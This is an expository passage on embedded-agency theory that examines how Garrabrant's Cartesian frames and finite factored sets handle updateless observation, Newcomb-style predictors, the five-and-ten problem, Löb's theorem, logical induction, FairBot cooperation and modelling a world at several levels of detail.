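An updateless agent also has to decide which possibilities to count. A commenter, Caspian, imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would refuse to pay Omega. If the agent initially assigns probability *p* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* to meeting Omega, being disposed to pay is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and being disposed to refuse is worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. Others replied that an agent facing Omega has no particular reason to expect No-mega as well, so *p* should be tiny. That seems right for this case, but the answer still depends on the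 agent's starting probabilities, which neither formalism supplies.

### Updateful and updateless observation

Garrabrant gives eight definitions of what it means for an agent in a frame to observe a finite partition of *W* and proves them equivalent. Two are versions of the familiar test for conditional policies. The other six form three pairs, each with one definition that requires suitable smaller frames to exist and one that specifies how to build them.

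The *additive* definitions use the product of frames, written &. In a product, the agent picks an option for every frame in advance, and the environment then picks which frame applies. An agent observes the partition {*S*₁, …, *S*ₙ} if its frame satisfies

$$C \simeq C_1 \,\&\, \cdots \,\&\, C_n \quad \text{with every world of } C_i \text{ in } S_i$$

where ≃ means biextensional equivalence. For the umbrella-carrier that sees the weather, *C*₁ contains only the rain column and *C*₂ only the sun column. Each has two rows, "umbrella" and "no umbrella". One choice from each gives the four policies.

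This matches the test for conditional policies. By the column lemma, each column belongs to exactly one part of the partition. The agent has every conditional policy exactly when it can freely combine its choices for each part, and the rows of the product are all of those combinations.

The *multiplicative* definitions use the tensor of frames, written ⊗. In a tensor, the agents of the smaller frames act as a team, and each member treats the others as part of its environment. The requirement is

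$$C \simeq C_1 \otimes \cdots \otimes C_n \quad \text{with the agent of } C_i \text{ powerless outside } S_i$$

An agent is *powerless outside* *S*ᵢ if, whenever one of its options leads to a world outside *S*ᵢ, all its other options would lead to the same world. The umbrella-carrier then becomes a team of two, one member deciding for rain and the other for sun. The frame for the member that decides for rain is

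| | rain | sun, other member picks umbrella | sun, other member picks none |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella if it rains | *ur* | *us* | *ns* |
| none if it rains | *nr* | *us* | *ns* |

The rows differ only in the rain column. An agent that is powerless outside a property also cannot change whether the property holds, so this single requirement covers both conditions in the factored-set definition.

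The last pair of definitions first gives the agent control over the partition, then takes it away but lets the agent keep the ability to make its other choices depend on which part the world is in. If this leaves the original frame unchanged up to equivalence, the agent could already observe the partition. The agent that chooses whether to carry an umbrella without seeing the weather fails this test, because the procedure adds the two weather-dependent policies it lacks.

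The equivalence has been proved. Readers who checked the proofs found several gaps, which have since been fixed. The final version requires *W* to be non-empty and treats an agent with no options as a separate case.

Garrabrant calls the additive definitions *updateful* and the multiplicative ones *updateless*. In the additive version, each smaller agent is promised that the world will be in its own part of the partition, so it can forget about all the other worlds, as an ordinary agent does when it updates on what it sees. In the multiplicative version, the other worlds remain, and each smaller agent is promised that its choices won't affect them. Because the definitions are equivalent, updating is harmless when an agent observes something in this sense.

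The mugging isn't such a case. Its heads and tails columns are each a frame with two rows, so their product has four rows, but the agent has only two options. An agent that deletes the heads column anyway sees a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing, and refuses to pay. The agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* should refuse for the same reason. Although embedded, it follows a form of evidential decision theory, predicting the consequences of each act by conditioning on that act.

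Garrabrant prefers the updateless version, even though it is more complicated, because he expects it to work better when observation is only approximate. It makes sense to say that an agent has a very small effect on worlds where it doesn't make the same observation, but a promise that those worlds don't exist is simply false. In Garrabrant's example, someone looking at a coin that landed heads might assume that their decision has no effect on the worlds where it landed tails. This assumption may be slightly wrong, but an embedded agent has to use approximations.

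He doesn't say how small is small enough, so this is a proposal. With probabilities and utilities, the formula for *V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*) gives a bound. If the agent's choice doesn't affect whether *E* happens, then acting as if *E* happens lowers expected utility by at most the probability that *E* doesn't happen times the largest difference in utility the choice could make in that case. For the mugging, the bound is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, close to the $4,950 that refusing costs on average. If the prize on heads were $1, the bound would be 50 cents and the agent could safely treat tails as observed.

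### Forecasts and causal loops

An agent forecasts the results of its possible acts and uses the forecast to choose. MIRI's *Saving Time*, Garrabrant's preamble to his work on factored sets, describes agency as "time travel" because a future result, through the forecast, helps to bring about the act that leads to it.

Newcomb's problem has a similar difficulty. The predictor fills the box before the agent acts, yet the decision seems to come first, because the contents depend on it. Garrabrant thinks it is correct but not enough to say that there are two kinds of time, physical and logical. For example, when two programs cooperate because each has proved that the other will, each seems to cause the other's cooperation.

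Garrabrant proposes distinguishing a coarse version of an event from the detailed event. A coarse model of the outcome comes first, then the act, then the actual, detailed outcome. In Newcomb's problem, a coarse model of the act comes first, then the predictor fills the box, then the agent acts.

Pearl's causal graphs handle this badly. A coarse description is a function of the detailed one, so the natural arrow runs from the detailed event to the coarse one, which is the wrong direction. Adding a path from the coarse node to the detailed node doesn't solve the problem, because we could then add a second copy of the coarse node after the detailed one, and nothing in the graph would determine which copy is the model and which is the consequence.

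By a short theorem, a question in a factored set never comes after a more detailed version of itself, because any factors that determine the detailed answer also determine the coarse one. The problem of the two copies also disappears, since two copies with the same content are the same partition.

In his interview with Garrabrant, Filan objected that forecasts can be wrong, and a wrong forecast isn't a function of what actually happens. Garrabrant agreed, but said that high-level models often treat things as exactly determined even when they aren't quite. A forecast that might be wrong also depends on the factors that could make it wrong. Unless those factors also affect the outcome, the forecast doesn't come before the outcome in the factored-set sense.

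He also told Filan that a hidden prediction creates no real loop. The agent's choice is then a single fact that affects both how the box is filled and what the agent does, and the only strange thing is that logical time and physical time run in opposite directions. Real loops arise when the agent can see a prediction of its own action, because it could then do the opposite. The agent also can't contain a complete simulation of itself, so any prediction it examines must leave something out.

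The transparent boxes are a case of this kind, since the contents reveal the prediction. In the model with three factors, the history of the plan for a full box contains only that plan. The history of the contents adds the predictor's accuracy, and the history of the actual act adds the plan for an empty box. Because the histories are nested in this way, the plan for a full box comes before the contents, which come before the act, and there is no loop.

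Garrabrant suggests *conditional time* as a further tool. *X* is before *Y* given an event *E* if

$$h(X \mid E) \subseteq h(Y \mid E)$$

The transparent boxes are an example of how this can reverse an order. Let *E* be the event that the agent's two plans agree, meaning that it does the same thing whatever it sees.

| Question | History | History given that the plans agree |
|---|---|---|
| Is the large box full? | plan if full, accuracy | plan if full, plan if empty, accuracy |
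| Which boxes does the agent take? | plan if full, plan if empty, accuracy | plan if full, plan if empty |

Without the condition that the plans agree, the contents come strictly before the act, because the agent may respond to what it sees. With the condition, the act comes strictly before the contents. An agent that ignores the contents is in effect facing a closed box, and people are tempted to put the act before the contents in the original Newcomb's problem too.

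Conditional time has been defined, but using it to remove loops is still a proposal, and Garrabrant says it isn't clear whether it has any important philosophical meaning. He suggested to Filan that agents might be recognisable as places where different versions of time conflict, and called this "a vague hope".

The example also avoids the hardest kind of loop, because Drescher's predictor predicts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Suppose instead that the predictor always correctly predicts what the agent actually does, and the agent always does the opposite of the prediction it sees. No possible world contains both this predictor and this agent. A factored set must have an element for every combination of its factors' values, so the predictor's rule and the agent's policy can't be separate factors unless we change the rule, restrict the agent or let the predictor make mistakes.

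## Do they handle self-reference and logical uncertainty?

An agent that knows its own source code and can prove theorems can work out its own action without a predictor, and then it has to reason about options it won't take. In the five-and-ten problem, a valid proof leads such an agent to turn down the larger of two sums of money.

### A proof that $10 is worse than $5

The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. In *Embedded Agency (full-text version)*, Demski and Garrabrant write this as two programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe, *U*, returns 5 if the agent returns 5, and 10 if the agent returns 10. The agent, *A*, spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

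$$[A = 5 \rightarrow U = x] \ \text{ and } \ [A = 10 \rightarrow U = y]$$

where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. We would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10.

Löb's theorem explains why this doesn't happen. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) states it for Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode proofs, so PA can express the sentence "φ has a proof in PA", written □φ.

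**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

We trust PA's proofs of every sentence, but by Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if φ is provable in PA, then φ" only when it also proves φ. If φ is a contradiction, that statement amounts to PA's consistency, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The standard proof uses a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ".

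- Suppose ψ is provable. Then PA proves "if ψ is provable, then φ". It can also check the proof of ψ, so it proves that ψ is provable. Therefore it proves φ.
- PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ. Together with the premise □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ.
- That is just what ψ says, so PA proves ψ, and therefore □ψ. It follows that PA proves φ.

Now let *P* be the sentence "if *A* returns 5, then *U* returns 5; and if *A* returns 10, then *U* returns 0". The argument about the agent runs as follows:

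1. Suppose *P* has a proof. The agent finds it, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of *P* is true as well. In logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is true whenever *p* is false.
4. So if *P* is provable, then *P* is true. PA can verify this from the code of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *P*. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

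(The search has a time limit, so a full argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The agent takes the $5 if the limit is high enough.)

The logic is valid, and *P* is true. But the second half of *P* holds only because the agent doesn't take the $10, so it is a mistake to read it as "taking the $10 would get me nothing". Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, and because it never takes the $10, it never sees evidence against its conclusion.

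Simple repairs don't work reliably. We could have the agent search for a proof about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take whichever action the proof shows is better. It would then take the $10, because the genuine proof is very short here. But the genuine proof gets longer as the universe gets harder to predict, while the spurious one hardly does. If we replace *U* with a convoluted program that provably does the same thing, the shortest proof is spurious again. Adding uncertainty doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can make the same mistake when reasoning about that case.

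### Options that someone has already listed

The Cartesian frame for this problem has two rows and one column.

| | the only environment |
|---|---|
| take the $5 | $5 |
| take the $10 | $10 |

Taking the $10 is obviously better only because whoever wrote the table already knew what each option leads to, which the agent failed to work out. Garrabrant treats free choice from a given set of acts as the theory's "most fundamental building block". A factored set has the same limitation. With two elements and one factor, "takes the $10" is counterfactable and the do-operation correctly returns $10, but someone had to put that element in *S*.

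Nothing in *W* or *S* represents a proof or the agent's source code. We could try to add them by including in each world whether *P* is provable. A frame must have a world for every pair of options, so the table then needs an entry for taking the $10 when *P* is provable. But the agent's code returns 5 in that case, so no run of the program matches that entry.

Deleting the impossible worlds doesn't help. By Löb's theorem, only one world is left, in which *P* is provable and the agent takes the $5. In any Cartesian frame over a single world, the agent's choice makes no difference to the outcome. A set with one element has no factors, because a factor must divide the set into at least two parts. So an option that the code rules out must either be included as a possible world or be left out, and in this problem leaving it out also removes the agent's choice.

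In *Category-theory-first approaches*, a group of notes on future work under the last post about Cartesian frames, Garrabrant points out that frames assume a set of possible worlds, including worlds that never become real, and that this assumption fits badly with logical uncertainty. He calls connecting the two "a major open problem". In the terms used here, both formalisms leave the five-and-ten problem untouched.

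The theory of frames contains one trace of self-reference, the policy of making a property false whenever it is true. An agent could follow this policy only if it observed what it controls. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes this as "diagonalizing", the logician's term for the kind of construction that produces ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem. The definitions exclude such policies, so no contradiction arises. But a programmer can still write an agent that searches for a proof of what it will do and then does the opposite. Logic can handle this program without excluding it, because as long as PA proves only true sentences, no such proof exists and the search fails.

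Garrabrant's notes also discuss a puzzle in which an agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action and must then choose, though its choice helps determine whether it receives the proof. He wants to say that deciding how to respond to a proof comes before the proof in "logical time". The proof also has to compress the agent's deliberation, or the agent couldn't take it in, so he suspects some details of the proof aren't true inputs to the choice. He hopes frames are a step towards treating inputs as a matter of degree. This is a proposal, and it doesn't define logical time.

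### Prices for unproved sentences

An agent that can't yet prove what it will do might assign probabilities to its possible actions. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that is certain of its own deterministic code must also be certain of its action. Logical uncertainty requires a kind of probability that can apply to a sentence before anyone has proved or refuted it.

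Like Cartesian frames, finite factored sets cannot represent logical uncertainty. An event is a set of elements, so two logically equivalent descriptions describe the same event and must have the same probability, even if nobody has noticed that they are equivalent.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016, does allow for logical uncertainty. Levine explains it as a stock market for sentences of arithmetic. On day *n*, a logical inductor gives each sentence φ a price ℙₙ(φ), which serves as its probability, while a slow process reveals theorems. The defining condition is that no trader who uses a polynomial-time strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

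As an example of what this rules out, suppose sentences of the form "this digit of π is a 7" each pay $1 if true, and the inductor keeps pricing them at 2 cents long before anyone computes the digits. If about a tenth turn out to be true, a trader who follows the simple rule of buying all of them would make money forever. The inductor therefore has to learn better prices, even though it can't compute the digits in time.

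Garrabrant says that after he and his colleagues discovered logical induction, one of their first ideas was to use its prices to infer *logical causality*, meaning which logical facts come before others. They considered using Pearl's methods, which he now thinks were bound to fail because so many logical facts are fixed functions of one another. Factored sets allow for such functions, so he thinks they are much closer to what is needed, but "still far from ready".

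### Three questions about two fair bits

The obstacle he names is the uniform distribution on a set of four elements. If two bits are fair and independent, each of the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 has probability 1/4. The earlier question *Match* carries the same information as the exclusive-or of the bits, which is 1 when they differ. Any two of the questions *First*, *Second* and *Match* are independent.

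But *First* isn't independent of the other two taken together, because they determine it. If the second bit is 0 and the bits match, the first bit must be 0:

$$P(\text{first is } 0,\ \text{second is } 0,\ \text{match}) = \tfrac14, \qquad P(\text{first is } 0)\,P(\text{second is } 0,\ \text{match}) = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac18$$

Orthogonality can't behave like this. If *First* shares no factor with *Second* and none with *Match*, it shares none with the two combined. A short argument shows that no factored set makes all three pairs orthogonal:

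- *Second* and *Match* together settle *First*, so *h*(*First*) ⊆ *h*(*Second*) ∪ *h*(*Match*).
- *First* is orthogonal to *Match*, so *h*(*First*) ⊆ *h*(*Second*).
- *First* is orthogonal to *Second*, so *h*(*First*) is empty. A question with an empty history has only one answer, but *First* has two.

If we treat each observed independence as a sign of orthogonality, these three contradict one another. With physical coins, we could call one of them a coincidence and expect it to vanish once we measure the coins precisely enough. With logical sentences, the equal probabilities aren't a coincidence, because an inductor with no useful information about two unrelated binary digits of π should assign a probability of about 1/2 to each digit being 1 and about 1/4 to each combination of values. Garrabrant expects this pattern to appear many times in logical induction, at least approximately.

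In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant traced the problem to rational probabilities such as 1/2 and 1/4, which an agent may adopt because it has no reason to favour one possibility over another. Filan suggested that the problem is more general, because any probability a computer assigns is computable and almost all real numbers are not. I think this overstates the problem. A finite factored set has only finitely many possible coincidences, each requiring the probabilities to satisfy a particular equation, and many rational probabilities satisfy none of these equations. The problem arises when probabilities are exactly symmetric, as they tend to be when an agent is ignorant.

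Garrabrant suggests fixing this by including the symmetry in the structure. A *symmetric factored set* would be a factored set with a group of permitted swaps, either of whole factors or of the parts within a factor. For strings of five bits, allowing any two positions to swap would leave only distributions in which the bits are independent and have the same bias. He introduced the idea as "formal but wrong" and didn't expect the fundamental theorem to carry over in a simple way.

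The two bits show why, if *First* and *Second* are the factors and swapping 0 and 1 is allowed in each. These swaps leave only the uniform distribution unchanged, so *First* and *Match* are independent in every permitted distribution, even though both have *First* in their histories. The independence now follows from the structure, as it should, but checking for disjoint histories no longer reveals it. A repaired theorem would need a new structural relation to identify such independence.

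Garrabrant thought he was more likely to work on this extension himself than on any other he listed in 2021, because it might be useful for embedded agency. Nobody seems to have published it. The posts that LessWrong collects under *Finite Factored Sets*, which run to November 2025, include several on infinite sets and on translating factored sets into Pearl's graphs, but none has a title that mentions symmetries. The main theorem Garrabrant and colleagues proved in 2024 still covers all distributions that make the factors independent, not just symmetric ones. Logical causality is therefore still a proposal with a known obstacle.

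### Two programs that prove each other's cooperation

Löb's theorem can also help agents. In an open-source prisoner's dilemma, each player is a program that reads the other's source code before choosing. Two programs could cooperate by checking that they are identical, but then a single difference in formatting would prevent cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and others, 2014) instead introduces FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

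Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof in PA, each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so φ is true. PA can prove this from the FairBots' code, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so both cooperate.

The reasoning has the same form as in the five-and-ten problem, but it does no harm here because FairBot acts on what the other program will do and never evaluates an action it won't take. FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some that use a different formal system. As long as PA proves only true sentences about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

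The original FairBot may search forever. Later versions search only for proofs up to a fixed length, and two such programs cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory of these bounded programs into Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Where an outcome depends on an open question about proof length, the computer-checked theorem states that dependence. It is still unknown how high the limit must be, and Levine lists the closely related question of how long the proofs from Löb's theorem must be as an open problem for mathematicians.

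In *Saving Time*, Garrabrant proposes removing the apparent causal loop between two FairBots by having an abstract proof of cooperation come before the program traces, the complete step-by-step records of the two runs. As he usually does, he separates a coarse version of an event from the detailed one. This is somewhat plausible here because a program can contain a short proof about its own behaviour but not a complete copy of its own trace.

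Writing this down as a factored set runs into the same difficulty as the five-and-ten problem. Two FairBots cooperate as a matter of logic, so "do both cooperate?" has only one answer and an empty history. It therefore comes before every other question, as does any question with only one possible answer, such as "is 2 + 2 equal to 4?". The code also fixes both traces, so they too have empty histories, and the traces and the proof each come before the other. To get a meaningful order, *S* would have to contain worlds in which FairBots defect. Choosing those worlds and their factors requires a theory of logical causality, which is the same obstacle as with the two fair bits.

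### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

The main tool for self-prediction elsewhere in the field is the *reflective oracle*. It answers queries about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program queries the oracle. An ordinary predictor can't do this for every program, because a program could query the predictor about its own output and then output the opposite.

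A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle may give either answer at that probability, so its answers are consistent with the program's behavior. The theory of Cartesian frames excludes policies that defeat their own conditions, whereas a reflective oracle gives programs of this kind a definite probability for each output.

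*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses these oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. The problem is to find beliefs for the players of a game so that each player gives nonzero probability to the others' best strategies, even though each player's best strategy depends on that player's own beliefs about the others. "Limit-computable" means that an algorithm can approximate the solution with guesses that eventually settle. It may never be clear that they have settled, so an agent with a deadline can't rely on having the final answer in time.

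*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on the same construction. Its agents predict their own actions and observations. Their hypotheses cover all computable universes and remain consistent when such agents predict one another. Two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate because each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's.

Work on logical induction also continues. Garrabrant told Filan that Demski was building on it more than anyone else. Logical induction takes time as given, but Garrabrant said "I don't know what time is yet", so he had gone back to more basic questions.

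None of this fully solves the five-and-ten problem. A prior over all computable universes gives some probability to every action, so an agent using it can condition on any action without dividing by zero. But if the agent almost never takes the $10, its prediction of what would happen if it did may come mostly from strange universes in which something has gone wrong, as with the agent that expects to turn right only if a cosmic ray has damaged it.

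## Can they describe one world at several levels of detail?

An embedded agent can't store every detail of its world, so it needs to model that world at several levels of detail, a problem Demski and Garrabrant list under embedded world-models. Both of Garrabrant's formalisms help more with this problem than with self-reference.

### Coarser worlds for the same frame

Let *W* be a set of detailed worlds and *V* a set of coarser ones, and let *p* be the function that sends each detailed world to the coarse world it belongs to. We can turn any frame over *W* into a frame over *V*:

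$$p^\circ(A, E, \cdot) = (A, E, \star), \qquad a \star e = p(a \cdot e)$$

The agent and the environment keep the same options, and only the entries in the cells change. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild give the example of someone who may or may not ask for chocolate.

| | only oranges | only apples | oranges and chocolate | apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
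| don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

Suppose this person values each fruit at 2 and chocolate at 3. If we replace each snack with its value, the first two columns become identical, and so do the last two. Deleting the duplicates leaves two columns, "fruit only" and "fruit and chocolate". The smaller table still contains everything that matters to the choice, and the person no longer has to model which fruit is in stock.

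Coarsening can also change what an agent observes. The umbrella-carrier that chooses without seeing the weather can't observe rain, but it counts as observing rain if the worlds record only the weather.

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | *r* | *s* |
| no umbrella | *r* | *s* |

The two options now look the same, so either one counts as "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none", and the agent therefore observes rain. But it hasn't learned anything about the weather. It has become the powerless bystander because it has only one distinguishable option.

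*Functors and Coarse Worlds*, a post in Garrabrant's original series, gives a better example because the agent still has real choices after the coarsening. An AI receives a number and must say whether it is prime. Working out the answer makes the AI hot. It can also guess and stay cool, or guess while wasting energy.

| Option | number is prime | number isn't prime |
|---|---|---|
| work it out, answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
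| work it out, answer incorrectly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| say "prime" without thinking | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| say "not prime" without thinking | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| waste energy, say "prime" | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| waste energy, say "not prime" | wrong, hot | right, hot |

The worlds also record whether the number is prime. If we ignore the heat, the AI can be right or wrong about primes and, separately, right or wrong about other numbers. It has an option for each of the four combinations, so it observes whether the number is prime. If we include the heat, it no longer observes this. It would need an option that matches the cool "prime" guess when the number is prime and the cool "not prime" guess otherwise, but no option is both right and cool in both cases.

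An AI that had only the four hot options would observe primality at both levels. The options of staying cool prevent this, because the AI can't work out the answer and also stay cool.

When an embedded agent responds to what it sees, its internal state usually differs from what it would have been under a fixed plan. If the worlds are described in enough detail to include that difference, the response does not count as a conditional policy in the formal sense. The agent may therefore observe very little under a complete description of the world, but a great deal under one that omits some of its own workings.

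*Functors and Coarse Worlds* also shows what coarsening preserves. If both levels can express a property, such as "the number is prime", the agent can ensure it at one level exactly when it can ensure it at the other, and the same goes for control. An agent that observes the property in the detailed frame also observes it in the coarse one, because options that lead to the same detailed world lead to the same coarse world. The converse can fail, as it does in the AI example.

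*Category-theory-first approaches* treats observation in a coarser world as a kind of partial observation. This helps with the umbrella-carrier that lacks only the option of carrying an umbrella just when it's sunny. That agent can't observe rain in the original worlds, but it can if the worlds stop recording what it carries on sunny days. This fits its freedom to decide what to do in the rain. However, the approach only identifies which details to ignore, and doesn't measure how close the agent comes to fully observing rain.

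### Filling the details back in

Going from coarse worlds to detailed ones is harder, because a coarse world usually corresponds to several detailed ones. Garrabrant lets the environment determine which one. Each new column combines an old column with a rule that picks one detailed world for every coarse world. The snack example has two such rules because "a snack worth 2" can be an apple or an orange. Combining them with the small table's two columns gives back the original four columns.

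In the umbrella example, refining the table that records only the weather lets the environment decide whether the agent has an umbrella. This gives the bystander's frame over the four original worlds, in which the agent no longer controls the umbrella. Refining a coarse frame in this way and then coarsening it always returns the original frame, apart from duplicates, but coarsening first and then refining can permanently lose some of the agent's control.

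The philosophers' version of the theory connects this to a problem raised by the statistician Leonard Savage. A *small world* is a decision problem coarse enough for the agent to handle, with states, acts and outcomes that it knows. The large world contains distinctions that the agent may not have concepts for. Savage asked what guarantees that the best act in the small world is also the best in the large one.

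The best option in a small world may not be the best in a larger world that includes more detail. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 to the AI and getting hot subtracts 6. In the small world, which leaves out heat, working out the answer is worth 10, and no guess is worth more. In the large world, working out the answer makes the AI hot, so it is worth 4. One of the two possible guesses is right at least half the time, so making that guess while staying cool is worth at least 5.

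If the agent's utility depends only on the coarse worlds, every option has the same expected utility at both levels and the problem disappears. The result about ensuring gives a weaker guarantee that doesn't depend on utilities. If a coarse plan is certain to produce a right answer, it is still certain to do so once we add the heat to the description. But a plan that relies on observing something may have drawbacks that the coarse frame leaves out. Garrabrant and his co-authors say only that they expect frames to help with Savage's problem. We have definitions of the maps between levels and some results about them, but no rule for deciding which details are safe to drop.

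### Detailed and coarse variables in one model

A single factored set can describe a world at several levels of detail, because detailed and coarse questions are both partitions of the same set *S*. The coarse partition merges some parts of the detailed one. For example, the temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles, so "what is the temperature?" is a coarser partition than "what is the energy of each particle?".

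In *Factored Space Models*, Garrabrant and colleagues argue that causal graphs can't do this properly. Their example has three variables. *X* is a list of detailed quantities, *Y* is their mean, and *Z* is the mean plus independent noise:

$$X = (X_1, \ldots, X_n), \qquad Y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i, \qquad Z = Y + N$$

These variables have the following relations:

- *X* and *Z* are independent given *Y*, because once we know the mean, the details tell us nothing more about *Z*.
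- *Y* and *Z* are independent given *X*, because *X* already fixes the mean, so *Z* can't tell us anything new about it.
- *Z* is not independent of *X* and *Y* taken together.

The natural graph is *X* → *Y* → *Z*. It gets the first and third relations right but misses the second, because nothing can block the direct arrow from *Y* to *Z*.

No other graph does better. If an arrow runs between two nodes in either direction, they are never d-separated, whatever else we know. So a graph that shows the first independence has no arrow between *X* and *Z*, and a graph that shows the second has none between *Y* and *Z*. That leaves *Z* with no arrows at all, and the graph then implies that *Z* has nothing to do with the other two. Splitting *X* into separate nodes doesn't help. The paper's own argument uses a general rule, called the intersection axiom, which d-separation obeys in every graph:

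$$\text{if } Z \perp X \mid Y \ \text{ and } \ Z \perp Y \mid X, \ \text{ then } \ Z \perp (X, Y)$$

This rule holds for probabilities when every combination of values is possible. But if *Y* is a function of *X*, some combinations have probability zero, such as a mean of 3 when all the details are 0.

The natural graph omits an independence, but it is often good enough for someone who already knows how the variables are related. The omission matters when inferring the graph from data. The classical method, which Mayer (2024) describes in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, extracts every independence among the variables and looks for graphs with exactly those separations, but in this case it finds none.

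We can model the example with a small factored set. Let *X* consist of two bits, *X*₁ and *X*₂, so the mean is 0, ½ or 1, and let the noise *N* be 0 or 1. The factors are *X*₁, *X*₂ and *N*, so the set *S* has eight elements. The table gives the history of each variable, which depends on what we know.

| What we know | History of *X* | History of *Y* | History of *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | *X*₁, *X*₂ | *X*₁, *X*₂ | *X*₁, *X*₂, *N* |
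| the mean *Y* | *X*₁, *X*₂ if the mean is ½, otherwise empty | empty | *N* |
| the details *X* | empty | empty | *N* |

The histories of *X* and *Z* share no factor given *Y*, and neither do those of *Y* and *Z* given *X*. With nothing given, the history of *Z* shares *X*₁ and *X*₂ with the histories of the other two variables. All three relations are correct. If the two bits are correlated, we can make the pair a single factor and get the same relations.

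*Factored Space Models* renames orthogonality *structural independence* and calls a set of possibilities written as a product of its factors a *factored space*. Its main theorem is the fundamental theorem in these terms, with a new proof. It generalises the d-separation theorem because it covers any variables on the space, including sums and averages, whereas d-separation applies only to nodes. The d-separation theorem follows by translating a graph into a factored space. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that whenever some graph captures exactly the independences in a distribution, some factored space model does too, but the converse is false.

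They also strengthen the theorem by showing that an independence is structural if it holds for every distribution in some small region around one distribution. An independence is an equation between polynomials, and two polynomials that agree throughout a region agree everywhere. So a coincidence like the one with the fair coin can't persist under every small change to the probabilities.

An older criterion, D-separation with a capital D, allows some nodes in a graph to be fixed functions of others, but Mayer points out that it ignores which functions they are. Suppose two bits are the factors, and we compute whether they match. If we then keep the second bit when they match and flip it when they don't, we get the first bit back. We used the second bit to compute this result, but the result doesn't depend on it. The result's history contains only the first bit, so structural independence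 correctly identifies it as independent of the second. Mayer also extends the theory beyond finite sets, so the details and the noise can be real numbers.

Garrabrant suggests using conditional orthogonality to say when a coarse description is good enough. If *M* records what the agent cares about, a summary *Y* of the details *X* should satisfy

$$X \perp M \mid Y$$

so that the agent misses nothing relevant by thinking in terms of *Y*. By this test, the mean is a good summary for an agent that cares only about *Z*, and a bad one for an agent that also cares about *X*₁. This is a proposal, which he calls vague and rough. It works as a check on a summary that someone has already found.

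The single set *S* is also a weakness. Its elements have to be detailed enough to answer the most detailed question anyone wants to ask, even if the agent only thinks about the temperature of a gas. An agent inside the world could keep a smaller factored set that describes only the coarse level, but then it couldn't relate the temperature to the particles. A coarse frame, by contrast, is a complete frame that the agent can use without the detailed one.

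### Separate models linked by maps

The main alternative keeps the levels apart. In *causal abstraction*, the detailed model and the coarse one are two causal models, and a map between them has to respect interventions. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate this with 99 voters and a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each vote. The coarse model has only the totals for three groups of 33 voters and the winner. One map, τ, turns votes into totals, and another, ω, turns interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the coarse one. The requirement for each permitted intervention *i* is

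$$P_{\text{coarse}}^{\,\omega(i)} = \tau\big(P_{\text{detailed}}^{\,i}\big)$$

Running an advertisement in the detailed model and then adding up the votes must give the same probabilities for the totals as running it in the coarse model. We allow interventions only on the advertisements, because it isn't clear what forcing the third voter to vote yes would correspond to in the coarse model. Beckers and Halpern show that this requirement alone is too weak, since it can link models that differ in important ways, and they define a series of stricter requirements.

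Cartesian frames are closer to causal abstraction than factored sets are, because they also use a map between two separate models, with the agent's options in place of interventions. Garrabrant and colleagues think causal abstraction separates the models because a single graph can't contain variables at both levels. In a factored set, we can ask directly whether one voter's choice is independent of a group's total. We can't do this with separate models, because neither model contains both variables.

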